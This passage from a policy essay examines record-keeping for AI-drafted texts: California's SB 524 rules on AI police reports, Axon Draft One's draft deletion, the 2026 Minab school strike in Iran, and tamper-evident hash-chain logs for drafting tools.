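SB 524 added section 13663 to the state's Penal Code. AGORA's *California SB 524*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the enacted text, which requires every police agency to have a policy on reports written fully or partly by AI. Each report must name every AI program the officer used and carry the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign the report to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true.

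The agency must then keep the first draft, meaning the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence," for as long as it keeps the official report. For the same period, it must maintain an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio that went into the report. Nobody has to decide whether a particular draft is important enough to keep. Neither the National Archives' AI memo nor the Joint Staff's records manual gives AI drafts the same protection.

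A lawyer can attack a witness's testimony by reading out an earlier statement that contradicts it, and police reports are a common source of such contradictions, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship. Under SB 524, an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat its words as the officer's own. The lawyer can presumably still ask why the officer changed them.

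Senator Jesse Arreguín's original bill, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), introduced in February 2025, covered interim drafts as well as the first and last. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police lobbying group, argued that keeping and labeling every version would burden short-staffed departments and expose them to lawsuits. The Assembly limited the duty to first drafts and narrowed the audit trail before passing the bill 50–17, according to a floor analysis, California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025).

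The table shows what the final law would preserve if it applied to the warehouse file.

| Part of the generation log | What SB 524 requires | Result for the warehouse file |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing | No trace of the request for a summary *supporting* a strike |
| System prompt | Nothing | No explanation for the missing section on civilians |
| Retrieved sources | The identity of any footage used | A list of the three reports, by analogy |
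| Model identifier | The program's name | The name of the drafting tool, but not the model version |
| First draft | The full text | The draft with "probable" |
| Later drafts | Nothing | No copy of what the lawyer received |
| Edit history | Nothing | "Confirmed" is visibly new, but its author isn't recorded |

The last row is less of a problem for police because one officer usually writes and signs the report. But at least three people worked on the warehouse summary, so an investigator with only the first and last versions would still have to ask who wrote "confirmed."

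Two gaps in the law could matter more to the police. Its definition of AI refers to software that writes from camera footage or an officer's dictated report, so it arguably doesn't cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot. And if an officer generates a second draft, the law requires police to keep only the first, even if the signed report is based on the second.

### Software that deleted its drafts

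The best-known program of this kind is Draft One, launched in April 2024 by Axon, the largest supplier of police body cameras in the United States. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and gives the transcript to a language model, which writes a narrative. The model doesn't process the video, so it leaves bracketed gaps for what nobody said aloud. The officer fills the gaps, corrects the text, signs an acknowledgment and, in many departments, pastes the result into a separate records system.

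In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. EFF found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version, so the draft was lost once the officer pasted the text and closed the window. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was "by design," because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

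Draft One had an audit trail, which police could cite when asked about oversight. It recorded when an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgment, but nothing about the wording. Some departments couldn't find their AI-written reports. Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 by searching for the words "Draft One," which appeared in a disclosure on its reports.

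According to *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that Draft One followed existing police practice, in which departments save only the final, approved report and only that version is open to discovery. Another Axon official said that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save each draft. EFF answered that a word-processed report has one author, whereas Draft One's text passes from a company's software to an officer, which makes two records. EFF has the better argument, because the officer can't explain why the software produced the words it did.

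Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025), dated a few weeks before EFF published its findings, describes a program in which a language model compares drafts with submitted reports and summarizes what officers changed, to help Axon improve the product. Axon could keep the summaries for up to seven years, with personal details removed, though agencies could opt out. Defense lawyers had no such access to the changes in their clients' cases.

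SB 524 was already before the legislature when EFF pointed out that Draft One, as it then worked, couldn't comply with it. The public defenders' association that sponsored the bill did so because it believed people in court deserve to know who wrote the police report.

### Early evidence on compliance

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 10, 2025. That month Fresno's police department, one of the first in the state to use Draft One, told the local radio station KVPR that it already had the disclosures and the audit trail. It was still working with Axon on how to store first drafts (KVPR, *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, 2025). Axon said it would comply.

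Axon scheduled a retention feature for December 2025. The feature saves the unedited draft as the officer first sees it, with the relevant metadata, and an administrator can download it later. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) mentions new legislation as the reason. Axon had deliberately avoided storing drafts but planned to start within about two months of the signing, which suggests that the obstacle had never been technical.

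But the feature is off by default, so that departments can first update their retention rules. A California department that installs Draft One and keeps the default settings is breaking the law. Another setting deletes a draft when the footage it was based on expires. That would also be illegal if the report is kept longer than the footage, and the guide warns departments against using the setting in that case. In one of Axon's records systems, redacting a narrative to seal part of a case deletes the whole original draft unless someone downloads it first.

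The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* passes the duties on to deputies. An instruction like this, or a software feature, shows that a department can follow the law. Only a check of actual files would show whether the drafts are there, and the statute doesn't require such a check or set a penalty for a missing draft.

### What a first draft can prove

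A recent Arizona case shows what can happen when a court knows that AI assisted with a police report but doesn't have the AI draft. On October 29, 2026, a state trooper stopped a car that was allegedly going over 100 miles an hour, reported smelling alcohol on the driver's breath and arrested the driver. The trooper's statement ended with a notice that Truleo, another AI product, had assisted with the report and that all the facts came from the officer. Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel couldn't tell whether AI had written the allegations, found that the court could not determine probable cause, and released the driver, who later missed a court date. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) quotes the order. In late November, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported that the county's prosecutors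 had written to police agencies about AI disclosures.

A saved draft could have helped Fenzel only if someone had attached it to the statement. SB 524 requires the department to keep the draft but doesn't require it to send the draft to the court, so a California judge deciding whether to hold someone overnight might be no better informed.

At trial there is more time, and comparing the first draft with the final report can settle some arguments about who wrote what. Suppose an officer testifies that a suspect kept both hands on the steering wheel, but the report says the suspect reached for the glove compartment, and the officer blames the AI for that sentence. The excuse fails if the sentence isn't in the first draft. If it is there, the officer didn't invent it while editing, but still signed a report containing it.

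Even then, the sentence may have come from the officer. Before Draft One writes anything, officers can type or dictate extra details, which the software works into the narrative. They can also generate a report from those details alone, without footage. In its guide, Axon tells officers to think of these notes as an informal memo "for your eyes only." Draft One doesn't store them, and the audit trail records only that the officer provided some. The first draft is "produced solely by artificial intelligence" in the sense that the model chose the words, but a claim in it may come from the camera recording or the officer's notes, or the model may have made it up. Without the prompt, the warehouse file would likewise not show where a claim came from.

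Comparing the draft with the final report also can't show which is true. If the draft says that a man "pulled away" and the report says that he "swung at me," the officer may have corrected a draft that the software based only on audio, or may have made up an assault. The video could show which happened. SB 524 requires the audit trail to identify the footage, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the footage as long as the report. A department could therefore comply with the section and, years later, still have both texts and the audit trail but not the video.

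### Why edit counts mislead

Supervisors may also want to use saved drafts to find out whether officers read what they sign. Research on people who edit AI drafts suggests that this takes more than counting changes.

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, some of which contained errors. Between 13 and 15 failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Medical Economics reported that most doctors missed serious mistakes. Doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, which corresponds to seven to nine of the 20 doctors. So for a typical error, at least four doctors edited the draft but still sent the mistake to the patient.

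A reviewer who took any edit as proof of careful reading would have been wrong about those doctors. The study was small. Nobody's health was at risk, so doctors may be more careful in a real clinic, though they may also be more tired.

A draft with few edits is just as ambiguous. An officer who signs a draft unchanged may have checked each sentence against the video and found nothing wrong, or may have signed without reading it, and the file would look the same. To tell which happened, a reviewer has to check the draft for errors against the footage or, in the warehouse case, the three reports.

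A high number of edits has even more possible explanations. The draft may have been bad, or the officer may have added something a microphone can't pick up, such as a smell or a gesture, or may simply dislike the software's style. Axon says it has a separate program that learns each agency's recurring style and formatting changes from pairs of drafts and reports, and deletes the pairs within six hours. A department that rewrites every date will have high edit counts for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

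Departments can also set Draft One to require a minimum share of the words to be edited, from 10 to 40 percent. Moved words count as edited. If the warehouse summary had 800 words, the most important edit in the file, the officer's change from "probable" to "confirmed", would be about a tenth of one percent of the text. Even at the 10 percent setting, the tool would have rejected the summary for too little editing. The officer could have met the minimum by moving an 80-word paragraph about the trucks to the top of the page, although that edit would tell the reader nothing.

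Another setting plants absurd sentences in the draft, and the software blocks the report until the officer removes them. One of Axon's examples is about a spy ring of highly trained squirrels. This forces the officer to look at the page, but such sentences are easy to spot. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) recounts a real error that was also easy to spot, in Heber City, Utah, where AI software picked up a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. An officer could catch both and still miss a wrong license plate. Planting believable errors would better test whether officers read the draft, but one could be left in an official report.

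An experienced reader can't make up for a missing draft, either. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) describes a blind study from May 2026 in which 92 supervisors, all sergeants or above whose job includes approving reports, assessed 80 police reports. Officers had written 20 of them with Draft One. The supervisors rated those 20 as less accurate, at about the 36th percentile rather than the 50th, but did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI. Twenty reports is a small sample, and the ratings measured the supervisors' judgments of accuracy, which aren't a check against the facts.

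### How long the reading takes

The time an officer spends on a report is another possible sign of review. Studies of police software have measured it, mainly to test the claim that the software saves time. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial with 85 participants in the patrol division of a medium-sized department, found that Draft One did not make report writing faster. According to Techdirt, the trial compared the times when officers started and filed each report.

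Police departments' own figures look very different. In Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, KQED reported in 2024. That wasn't a randomized comparison, so officers may have used the software for simpler incidents. Anchorage gave up Draft One after a three-month trial because officers had to spend some of the time they saved reviewing drafts, EFF reported. In medicine, a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and clinics also found that AI drafts could add to clinicians' editing work, according to C4TBH.

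A supervisor cannot tell from these figures whether the fast officers had good drafts or did not read them. If Fort Collins did save 15 minutes a report, its officers could have spent less time thinking as well as typing.

The time between the draft and the signature is more useful than an edit count, because it limits how long the officer could have spent reading. Draft One's audit trail already records both times. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word draft takes two and a half minutes to read, not counting the time needed to check it against the video. An officer who signed after 30 seconds could not have reviewed the draft carefully, however many edits were recorded. A long interval is much weaker evidence, since the officer may have been doing something else.

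Patterns across many files are better evidence than any one file. Suppose most officers in a unit correct a name or a number in one draft out of five, but one officer has signed 200 drafts without changing any. All 200 could have been correct, but a supervisor would have good reason to check some against the video. An inspector general could do the same with target summaries if the headquarters had saved the drafts.

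### What carries over to strike files

The most useful part of SB 524 for the military is its simplicity. California police must keep the first AI draft regardless of who saw it or whether anyone thought it worth keeping, while under the federal working-files rule a draft's status depends partly on whether the officer showed it to anyone. A headquarters could add California's rule to its file plan for target files in one sentence. Storage would cost little, since a first draft is a page or two of text.

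The audit trail would need more adaptation. Police reviewers can compare both texts with the source material, which is mostly a recording of the event. A target summary usually rests on other analysts' interpretations of the evidence, so the file would have to identify their reports and the passages the software used. Even then, the reviewer of the warehouse file could learn that the claim about weapons was eight years old, but not whether it had ever been true.

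The clause on officers' statements deserves copying too. A military version might provide that an AI draft isn't the command's assessment. Officers would then have less reason to fear a saved draft containing a foolish sentence they later deleted, or to write the draft on a private account.

A police officer writes the report after the arrest or the use of force, so the saved draft mainly helps someone judge what has already happened. A target summary is written before the strike, so comparing it with the first draft could prevent a mistake. For example, the drafting tool could show the commander that "confirmed" had replaced "probable." A headquarters that only stored the draft, as California requires of police departments, would miss that chance.

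The hardest part of California's rule to reproduce in the military is an outside reader with a reason to check the drafts. A person accused of a crime has a lawyer with a strong motive to find the sentence that changed, and the officer may have to explain the change under oath. California keeps police narratives out of public records requests, as EFF notes in its guide to requesting them, so the law depends heavily on courts and lawyers to make use of the drafts. After a strike there is usually no defendant and no trial. The family of someone killed in the warehouse might never learn that a summary existed, and the people allowed to open the file mostly work for the organization that wrote it.

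People outside a police department can also refuse its paperwork. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any police narrative written with AI, and Arizona police lost an arrest within days because of Fenzel's order. Those refusals give a department a practical reason to keep good records before any investigation starts. In a military headquarters, the closest equivalent is the lawyer who reviews the strike, who could decline to clear a summary submitted without its first draft.

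## The 2026 Iran strikes: what reviewers need and what recording costs in time

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in what the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. On the first day, an American missile struck a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. An investigator of that strike has many of the same questions as the investigator in the warehouse case. But a headquarters that handles a thousand targets a day has less than a minute and a half for each, so any record that officers have to write by hand takes time from checking the target.

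### What AI did in the campaign

Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Just Security puts the first day's total at ten times what the military could process before it had Maven. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites a *New Yorker* report that a user needs four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it.

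Most of Maven's work isn't drafting, but at least two language models were used in the war. Small Wars Journal reports that the military used Claude on the first day. In June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said under oath that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows. Those workflows helped deliver "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours."

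That sentence is the most specific official account of a language model's part in the strikes, but it is still vague. "Contributed to workflows" could mean that Grok ranked targets, summarized reports or reformatted a table. The officer had little reason to go into detail, having written the statement for a lawsuit against xAI rather than for a review of the strikes. Because the war involved two companies' models, a reader of a target file would need the model identifier to know which of them, if either, wrote a given paragraph.

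### The school in Minab

The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of the base. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that officers at US Central Command, the joint headquarters for the Middle East, created the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

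Newer information existed. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025, about two months before the strike, shows people apparently playing in the yard. Yuan (2026), writing for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, takes these details from CNN's reporting. An analyst had also identified the school in a 2019 note, but the note was stored in a tool with no link to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

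The military's old target database, MIDB, and its newer one, MARS, also carried warnings that users had to update the information on Iran before relying on it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the platform on which staff developed targets included alerts to that effect. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency," according to sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the ones that seemed most dangerous, such as missile launchers and aircraft. The supposed naval base in Minab was a lower priority, and nobody had updated its entry when the war began.

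In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) report at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

There is no public finding that a language model caused the strike, and Just Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error. The New York Times reported in March that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. But O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes given in media reports. Both accounts could be true. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that people had failed to update a database while others "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal." On that view, the software did what its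 makers intended but worked so fast that nobody had time to notice the old date.

It isn't publicly known whether a language model handled the school's target file. A generation log would show whether one did, and it could just as easily rule out a software fault as reveal one.

### An investigation without published findings

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the site of the school had been hit. According to the same story in the Iron Mountain Daily News (2026), commanders knew they had carried out strikes nearby, but confirming Iran's claims took time. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard check on what a strike hit, and those stages pointed to the United States.

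The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that it would take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April. On May 19, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end," according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). As of November 26, the Pentagon hadn't released them.

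The assessment's third stage, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this delay unprecedented for a notable strike. They also said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews, so that officers still planning strikes couldn't learn from them. A US official disputed part of this account, saying that the independent investigation was supposed to replace the third stage and that the delay came from failures going back years. The sources pointed to another motive. In 2025 a third-stage assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program, and the DIA's director later lost the job.

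This history limits what anyone can claim for a generation log. According to one of CNN's sources, the military understood within days that old intelligence was the problem, and it didn't need prompts or drafts to work that out. A log also wouldn't have made the Pentagon publish. But "outdated data" explains only how the school got onto the list, not why it stayed there after the software displayed a warning, and individual officers might have to answer for leaving it there.

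### Which questions a log could answer

| Question about Minab | Record that could answer it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| How old was the information on the building? | Source dates | Why nobody had updated it |
| Did a warning appear on this target, and who saw it? | A log of alerts, with user names and times | Whether the user took it in |
| Who bypassed the warning? | Approval records | Whether a superior had told them to |
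| Did anyone open the image from December 2025? | The audit trail of the image archive | What that person noticed in it |
| Did a language model summarize or rank the target? | Prompts, drafts and model identifier | Why the model chose its words |
| Did the summary drop a doubt that the sources contained? | Retrieved sources beside the draft and edit history | Whether the commander would have acted on the doubt |
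| How many people died, and who were they? | None of these records | Everything, without evidence from the ground |

The second and third rows matter most in this case, and a generation log could easily lack the information they require. The warnings came from the databases, not from a model. If a drafting tool fetched the entry for the Minab base and passed only its text to the model, the log would accurately record what the model received but would not show that the entry had carried a warning. The tool would have to save the warning with the passage and record whether it showed the warning to the officer.

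A log of approvals would also show how commanders bypassed the alerts. An officer may have looked at the warning on the Minab entry and dismissed it, or someone may have accepted several hundred stale entries in one step, in which case no one made a decision about the school. The press accounts fit both versions, and each would lead an investigator to different people.

The 2019 note is a harder problem, because a log of retrieved sources lists only what the software found. The note was in a tool that the database couldn't reach, so it would be missing from the log, just as it was missing from the target file. An investigator could learn that nobody retrieved the note, but only after finding out some other way that it existed.

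Saving earlier versions would also help reviewers examine events after the strike. Trump publicly blamed Iran, and Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* traces this to an early intelligence assessment that the missile might be Iranian, which officials dismissed almost immediately. With both versions of the assessment and their delivery times, a reviewer could tell what the president knew when he spoke.

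### Lessons from earlier reviews

US military investigators have long relied on the military's own records. In 2020, researchers from Columbia Law School and the Center for Civilians in Conflict published a study of 228 US military investigations and found that investigators seldom visited the site or interviewed civilian witnesses. When the internal record is thin, investigators often have nothing else to consult and can reject a claim that is true. The journalist Azmat Khan, who obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's assessments of civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, reported in 2021 that reviewers had often rejected claims because they had no video or couldn't match the claim to a logged strike.

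It is also easier to allege that someone falsified a record typed by hand than one that software wrote at the moment of a strike. In March 2019, American aircraft bombed a crowd near Baghuz, Syria. An Air Force lawyer ordered a unit to preserve the video, and later alleged that personnel had made false entries in strike logs to hide what happened. A Pentagon review in 2022 found no violation of the law of war but faulted how commands had reported and handled the case.

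The drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children, left a much better record. The Air Force's inspector general watched the footage and found a child visible about two minutes before the missile launched. The strike team had missed the child, which the inspector general thought was easy to do in real time. Reviewers would need to read a saved log with the same caution, because someone who reads the Minab file today already knows about the school and will see the old date immediately, but an officer working through hundreds of other entries might not have.

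### What the law of war requires of records

Under customary international law, states must investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed. A Pentagon directive from 2020 also requires units to report credible information about possible violations, so that the department can investigate them. Neither rule specifies which records to keep, and no treaty mentions prompts. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy published guidelines in 2019 that advise armed forces to record their operations and preserve evidence, but the guidelines aren't binding.

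The need for records follows more directly from the rules on attack. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence in Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to a Just Security analysis, the Guard Corps' naval buildings on the same block were a lawful target, so the dispute is about the school building.

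A mistaken strike isn't automatically a war crime. Lawyers judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them when they decided. This standard is often called the Rendulic rule, after a German general whom an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted on one charge in 1948 because he had honestly misread his situation. To apply it, an investigator needs the target entry as it stood on February 28. If analysts corrected the entry on March 1 and the database overwrote the old text, the investigator would find an accurate description of a school but no record of what the commander had seen.

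The standard also gives commanders a reason to want good records, because an officer who saw no warning can prove it with a complete log of alerts. Without that log, the officer has only their own word to counter a news report that commanders ignored the warnings.

### A target every 86 seconds

A thousand targets a day is one about every 86 seconds. Suppose an officer had to write a short note for each one, naming the sources, their dates, any use of AI and the reason for approval. If each note took five minutes, a day's notes would take about 83 staff hours, which is full-time work for seven people on 12-hour shifts.

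| Pace | Time per target | Staff hours a day for five-minute notes | People on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 a day, roughly the pace before Maven | 14 minutes | 8 | 1 |
| 500 a day, the average in the sworn statement | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 42 | 4 |
| 1,000 a day, the first day in Iran | 86 seconds | 83 | 7 |

Seven people is a small number for a headquarters running a war. The notes wouldn't necessarily slow the strikes either, since three or four people could be writing at any moment while work on other targets continued. Finding the right seven is difficult because, although a clerk can copy a date, only someone who worked on the target can explain the decision. In February those analysts were already too busy to update the database. If comparing an old entry with recent images takes half an hour (an invented figure, perhaps a low one), the same 83 hours would be enough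 to recheck 166 targets. A headquarters that could spare those hours should use them for rechecking.

Notes that officers write themselves would probably also get worse as the pace rose. By the four-hundredth target, a tired officer is likely to paste in the same sentence as before, and the file would contain a reason nobody had thought about.

Automatic capture saves nearly all of this time. The prompt, the retrieved passages and the draft already pass through the software, which can save a copy of each without any action by the officer. It can also store the model's name, the alerts on the screen and the time of each of those four clicks. The remaining costs are mostly for storage and engineering.

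Software can't capture the officer's reasons, though. A reasonable compromise is to ask for a reason only when an officer dismisses a warning. If 100 of the thousand targets carried warnings and each reason took 30 seconds to type, the typing would take 50 minutes a day across the whole headquarters. But in Iran the warning seems to have applied to the country's targets in general. Typing a reason for all thousand would take a little over eight hours, which is still less than one person's shift. The greater danger is that commanders would turn the question off or give a single answer for the whole list.

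Reading the logs also takes time, but it can be done later. An inspector who drew 50 files from the first day and spent an hour on each would need 50 hours, but could do the work a week or a month afterward, when no crew in the air is waiting for an answer. The Pentagon now has fewer people for such work. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a civilian-protection program begun in 2022. The program had called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were.

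### Commanders' case for speed, and the reply

Cooper said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." For some targets this is plainly right. A mobile launcher may fire or drive away within minutes, and a delay could let its missile kill people. Iran could also be surprised only once, so there was a military reason to hit as many fixed sites as possible on the first day, before Iran could move what was inside them.

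Critics reply that people can't properly review targets at this speed. Witnesses told Congress on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target, and that "mistakes will be made." Feldstein also thinks leaders have confused the number of strikes with success. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

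Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, worries more about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" than about whether a human or a machine decides. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can produce the same errors faster. Lewis said militaries could ask vendors for features that prevent such harm but rarely do.

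Commanders' argument for speed is a serious objection to long reviews and handwritten notes, but a weak one to automatic capture, which doesn't make anyone wait. It is also weaker for fixed targets than for launchers. The Minab compound had been in the database for years, and the image of people in the schoolyard was about two months old when the war began. An analyst could have compared the image with the database entry in January without delaying any strikes. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to make such comparisons automatically, by checking each entry against public services like Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. At a thousand targets a day, even a 5 percent mismatch rate would give that person 50 entries to examine, and reviewers could check the log to see whether anyone had examined them before the launch.

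## Building a log: contents, replay and storage

A log can show whether anyone examined a warning before a launch only if the software recorded the examination and nobody has altered the file since. A headquarters can build a drafting tool that reliably records what the officer and the commander saw, and storing the record is cheap. But it usually can't count on getting the same summary by rerunning the drafting session, so the log has to contain the text itself.

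### A design for the log

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), from Brown University, describes one of the most complete log designs. The log covers a model's whole life cycle, from its training data to its daily use and any later incidents.

Software writes many of the log entries. It adds one when engineers train, test or deploy a model, when someone changes the prompt templates or search settings, and when a user sends a request and the model responds. People write the other entries, which record approvals, risk waivers (permission to depart from a normal safeguard) and formal statements of compliance. Each of these includes the name of the person responsible, the reason for the decision, what it covers and any limits on it.

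For the warehouse tool, entries on configuration changes would show who last rewrote the system prompt and when. After Minab, investigators could have used waiver entries to see who bypassed the warnings about old data, for which targets and why.

Every entry has the same core fields: a time, a person or program, an event type, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so a reviewer can find everything that happened to one tool in one week. Organizations can add their own requirements, such as an approval entry before any deployment. A headquarters could similarly block a summary from going to the commander until its first draft is in the log.

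Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source prototype that attaches to common AI software. It writes each event as one line in a text file, and a second program checks the file for tampering. The prototype showed that developers can add such a log with few changes to their code. Ojewale and colleagues call the extra work modest but give no timings, and they leave tests with real auditors to future research.

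The prototype has a more serious gap for strike files. For each user request, it saves digital fingerprints of the request and response, plus at most a short preview. This protects privacy, and the design generally uses such metadata instead of full text. But an investigator with only the fingerprints could confirm that a draft found elsewhere was the original, but couldn't read the word "probable" in the log, so a strike log needs the full text as well.

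### How a hash chain exposes changes

The fingerprint is called a hash. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and changing even one letter of the text produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the software uses that earlier hash to calculate the new entry's hash.

Here is a chain of three entries for the warehouse. The hashes are invented, and shortened because the prototype uses SHA-256, whose hashes are usually written as 64 characters. The first entry has no predecessor, so the prototype puts "GENESIS" where the previous entry's hash would go.

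| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:12, the tool drafts a summary with "probable" | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:25, the officer changes "probable" to "confirmed" | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 15:40, the commander approves the summary | b94a | 20df |

Suppose someone wants to blame the software for the strike. They change "probable" to "confirmed" in entry 1 and delete entry 2. The checking program recalculates the hash of entry 1 and gets 51f8 instead of 7c1e. It also finds that entry 3 refers to an entry with the hash b94a, but no entry in the log now has that hash. Either mismatch is enough to show that someone altered the log.

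A forger who controls the whole file could recalculate every hash, and the new chain would pass the check. Cutting off the end of the chain is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without entry 3. Keeping a copy of the latest hash somewhere the forger can't reach guards against both. If the drafting tool had sent 20df to the inspector general's office at 15:40, neither trick would have worked. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that a log under the operator's own control still requires outsiders to trust the operator, and describes timestamps from outside services as one solution.

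Such a log adds little computing time or storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a stronger version and tests it on simulated work. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, and it detected every edit, deletion and reordering in the tests, with no false alarms. At a thousand targets a day and 50 model calls per target, the delay would total 2.4 seconds of computing a day.

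Their version also groups entries into a Merkle tree. The software hashes the entries, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and repeats this until a single hash represents the whole group. An inspector can then verify one entry without receiving the others, which helps when most of the log is classified. The proof stays short even for huge logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

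Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, but they recommend this mainly for disputes between organizations that share no trusted third party. For internal audits, they consider it sufficient to keep a hash chain on write-once storage, where software can add data but never overwrite it. Write-once storage is already common in finance. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that US securities brokers must keep electronic records either on write-once storage or with an audit trail that can recreate anything someone alters or deletes.

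A hash chain protects only the entries added to it, so it can't reveal an edit that the officer makes in a word processor. An intruder who takes over the computer can also add false entries, which the chain will protect in the same way as true ones.

### A minimal entry for the warehouse

Ren and colleagues reviewed research on AI agents that trade stocks and found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. They sketch a complete record for one invented stock order. The table shows such a record for the warehouse summary, also with invented values.

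| Field | Logged value | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| User | The intelligence officer's account | Whom to interview |
| Time | May 4, 2026, 14:12 | What information existed by then |
| System prompt version | Version 7, with its full text | Whether the tool asked for a section on civilians |
| Prompt | "Write a two-page summary supporting a strike on the warehouse." | That the officer asked for a case in favor |
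| Retrieved sources | Report A, April 28, 2026, hash 3fa0; Report B, May 1, 2026, hash c67d; Report C, March 11, 2018, hash 09be; text of all passages used | That the only mention of weapons was eight years old |
| Model identifier | Exact name and version, and the service that ran it | Which other summaries the same model wrote |
| Settings | Temperature 0, random seed, length limit, server software version | How much chance affected the wording |
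| Output | Full draft, with "probable" | What the officer received |
| Edits | 14:25, officer, "probable" to "confirmed"; 14:30, lawyer, new paragraph | Who strengthened the claim |
| Approval | Commander, 15:40, with the hash of the signed version | Exactly which text the commander approved |

The edits and the approval came after 14:12, and the log doesn't allow old entries to be rewritten, so the software would record them as new entries that refer to the draft's hash. It would show the entries together when a reviewer opens the file.

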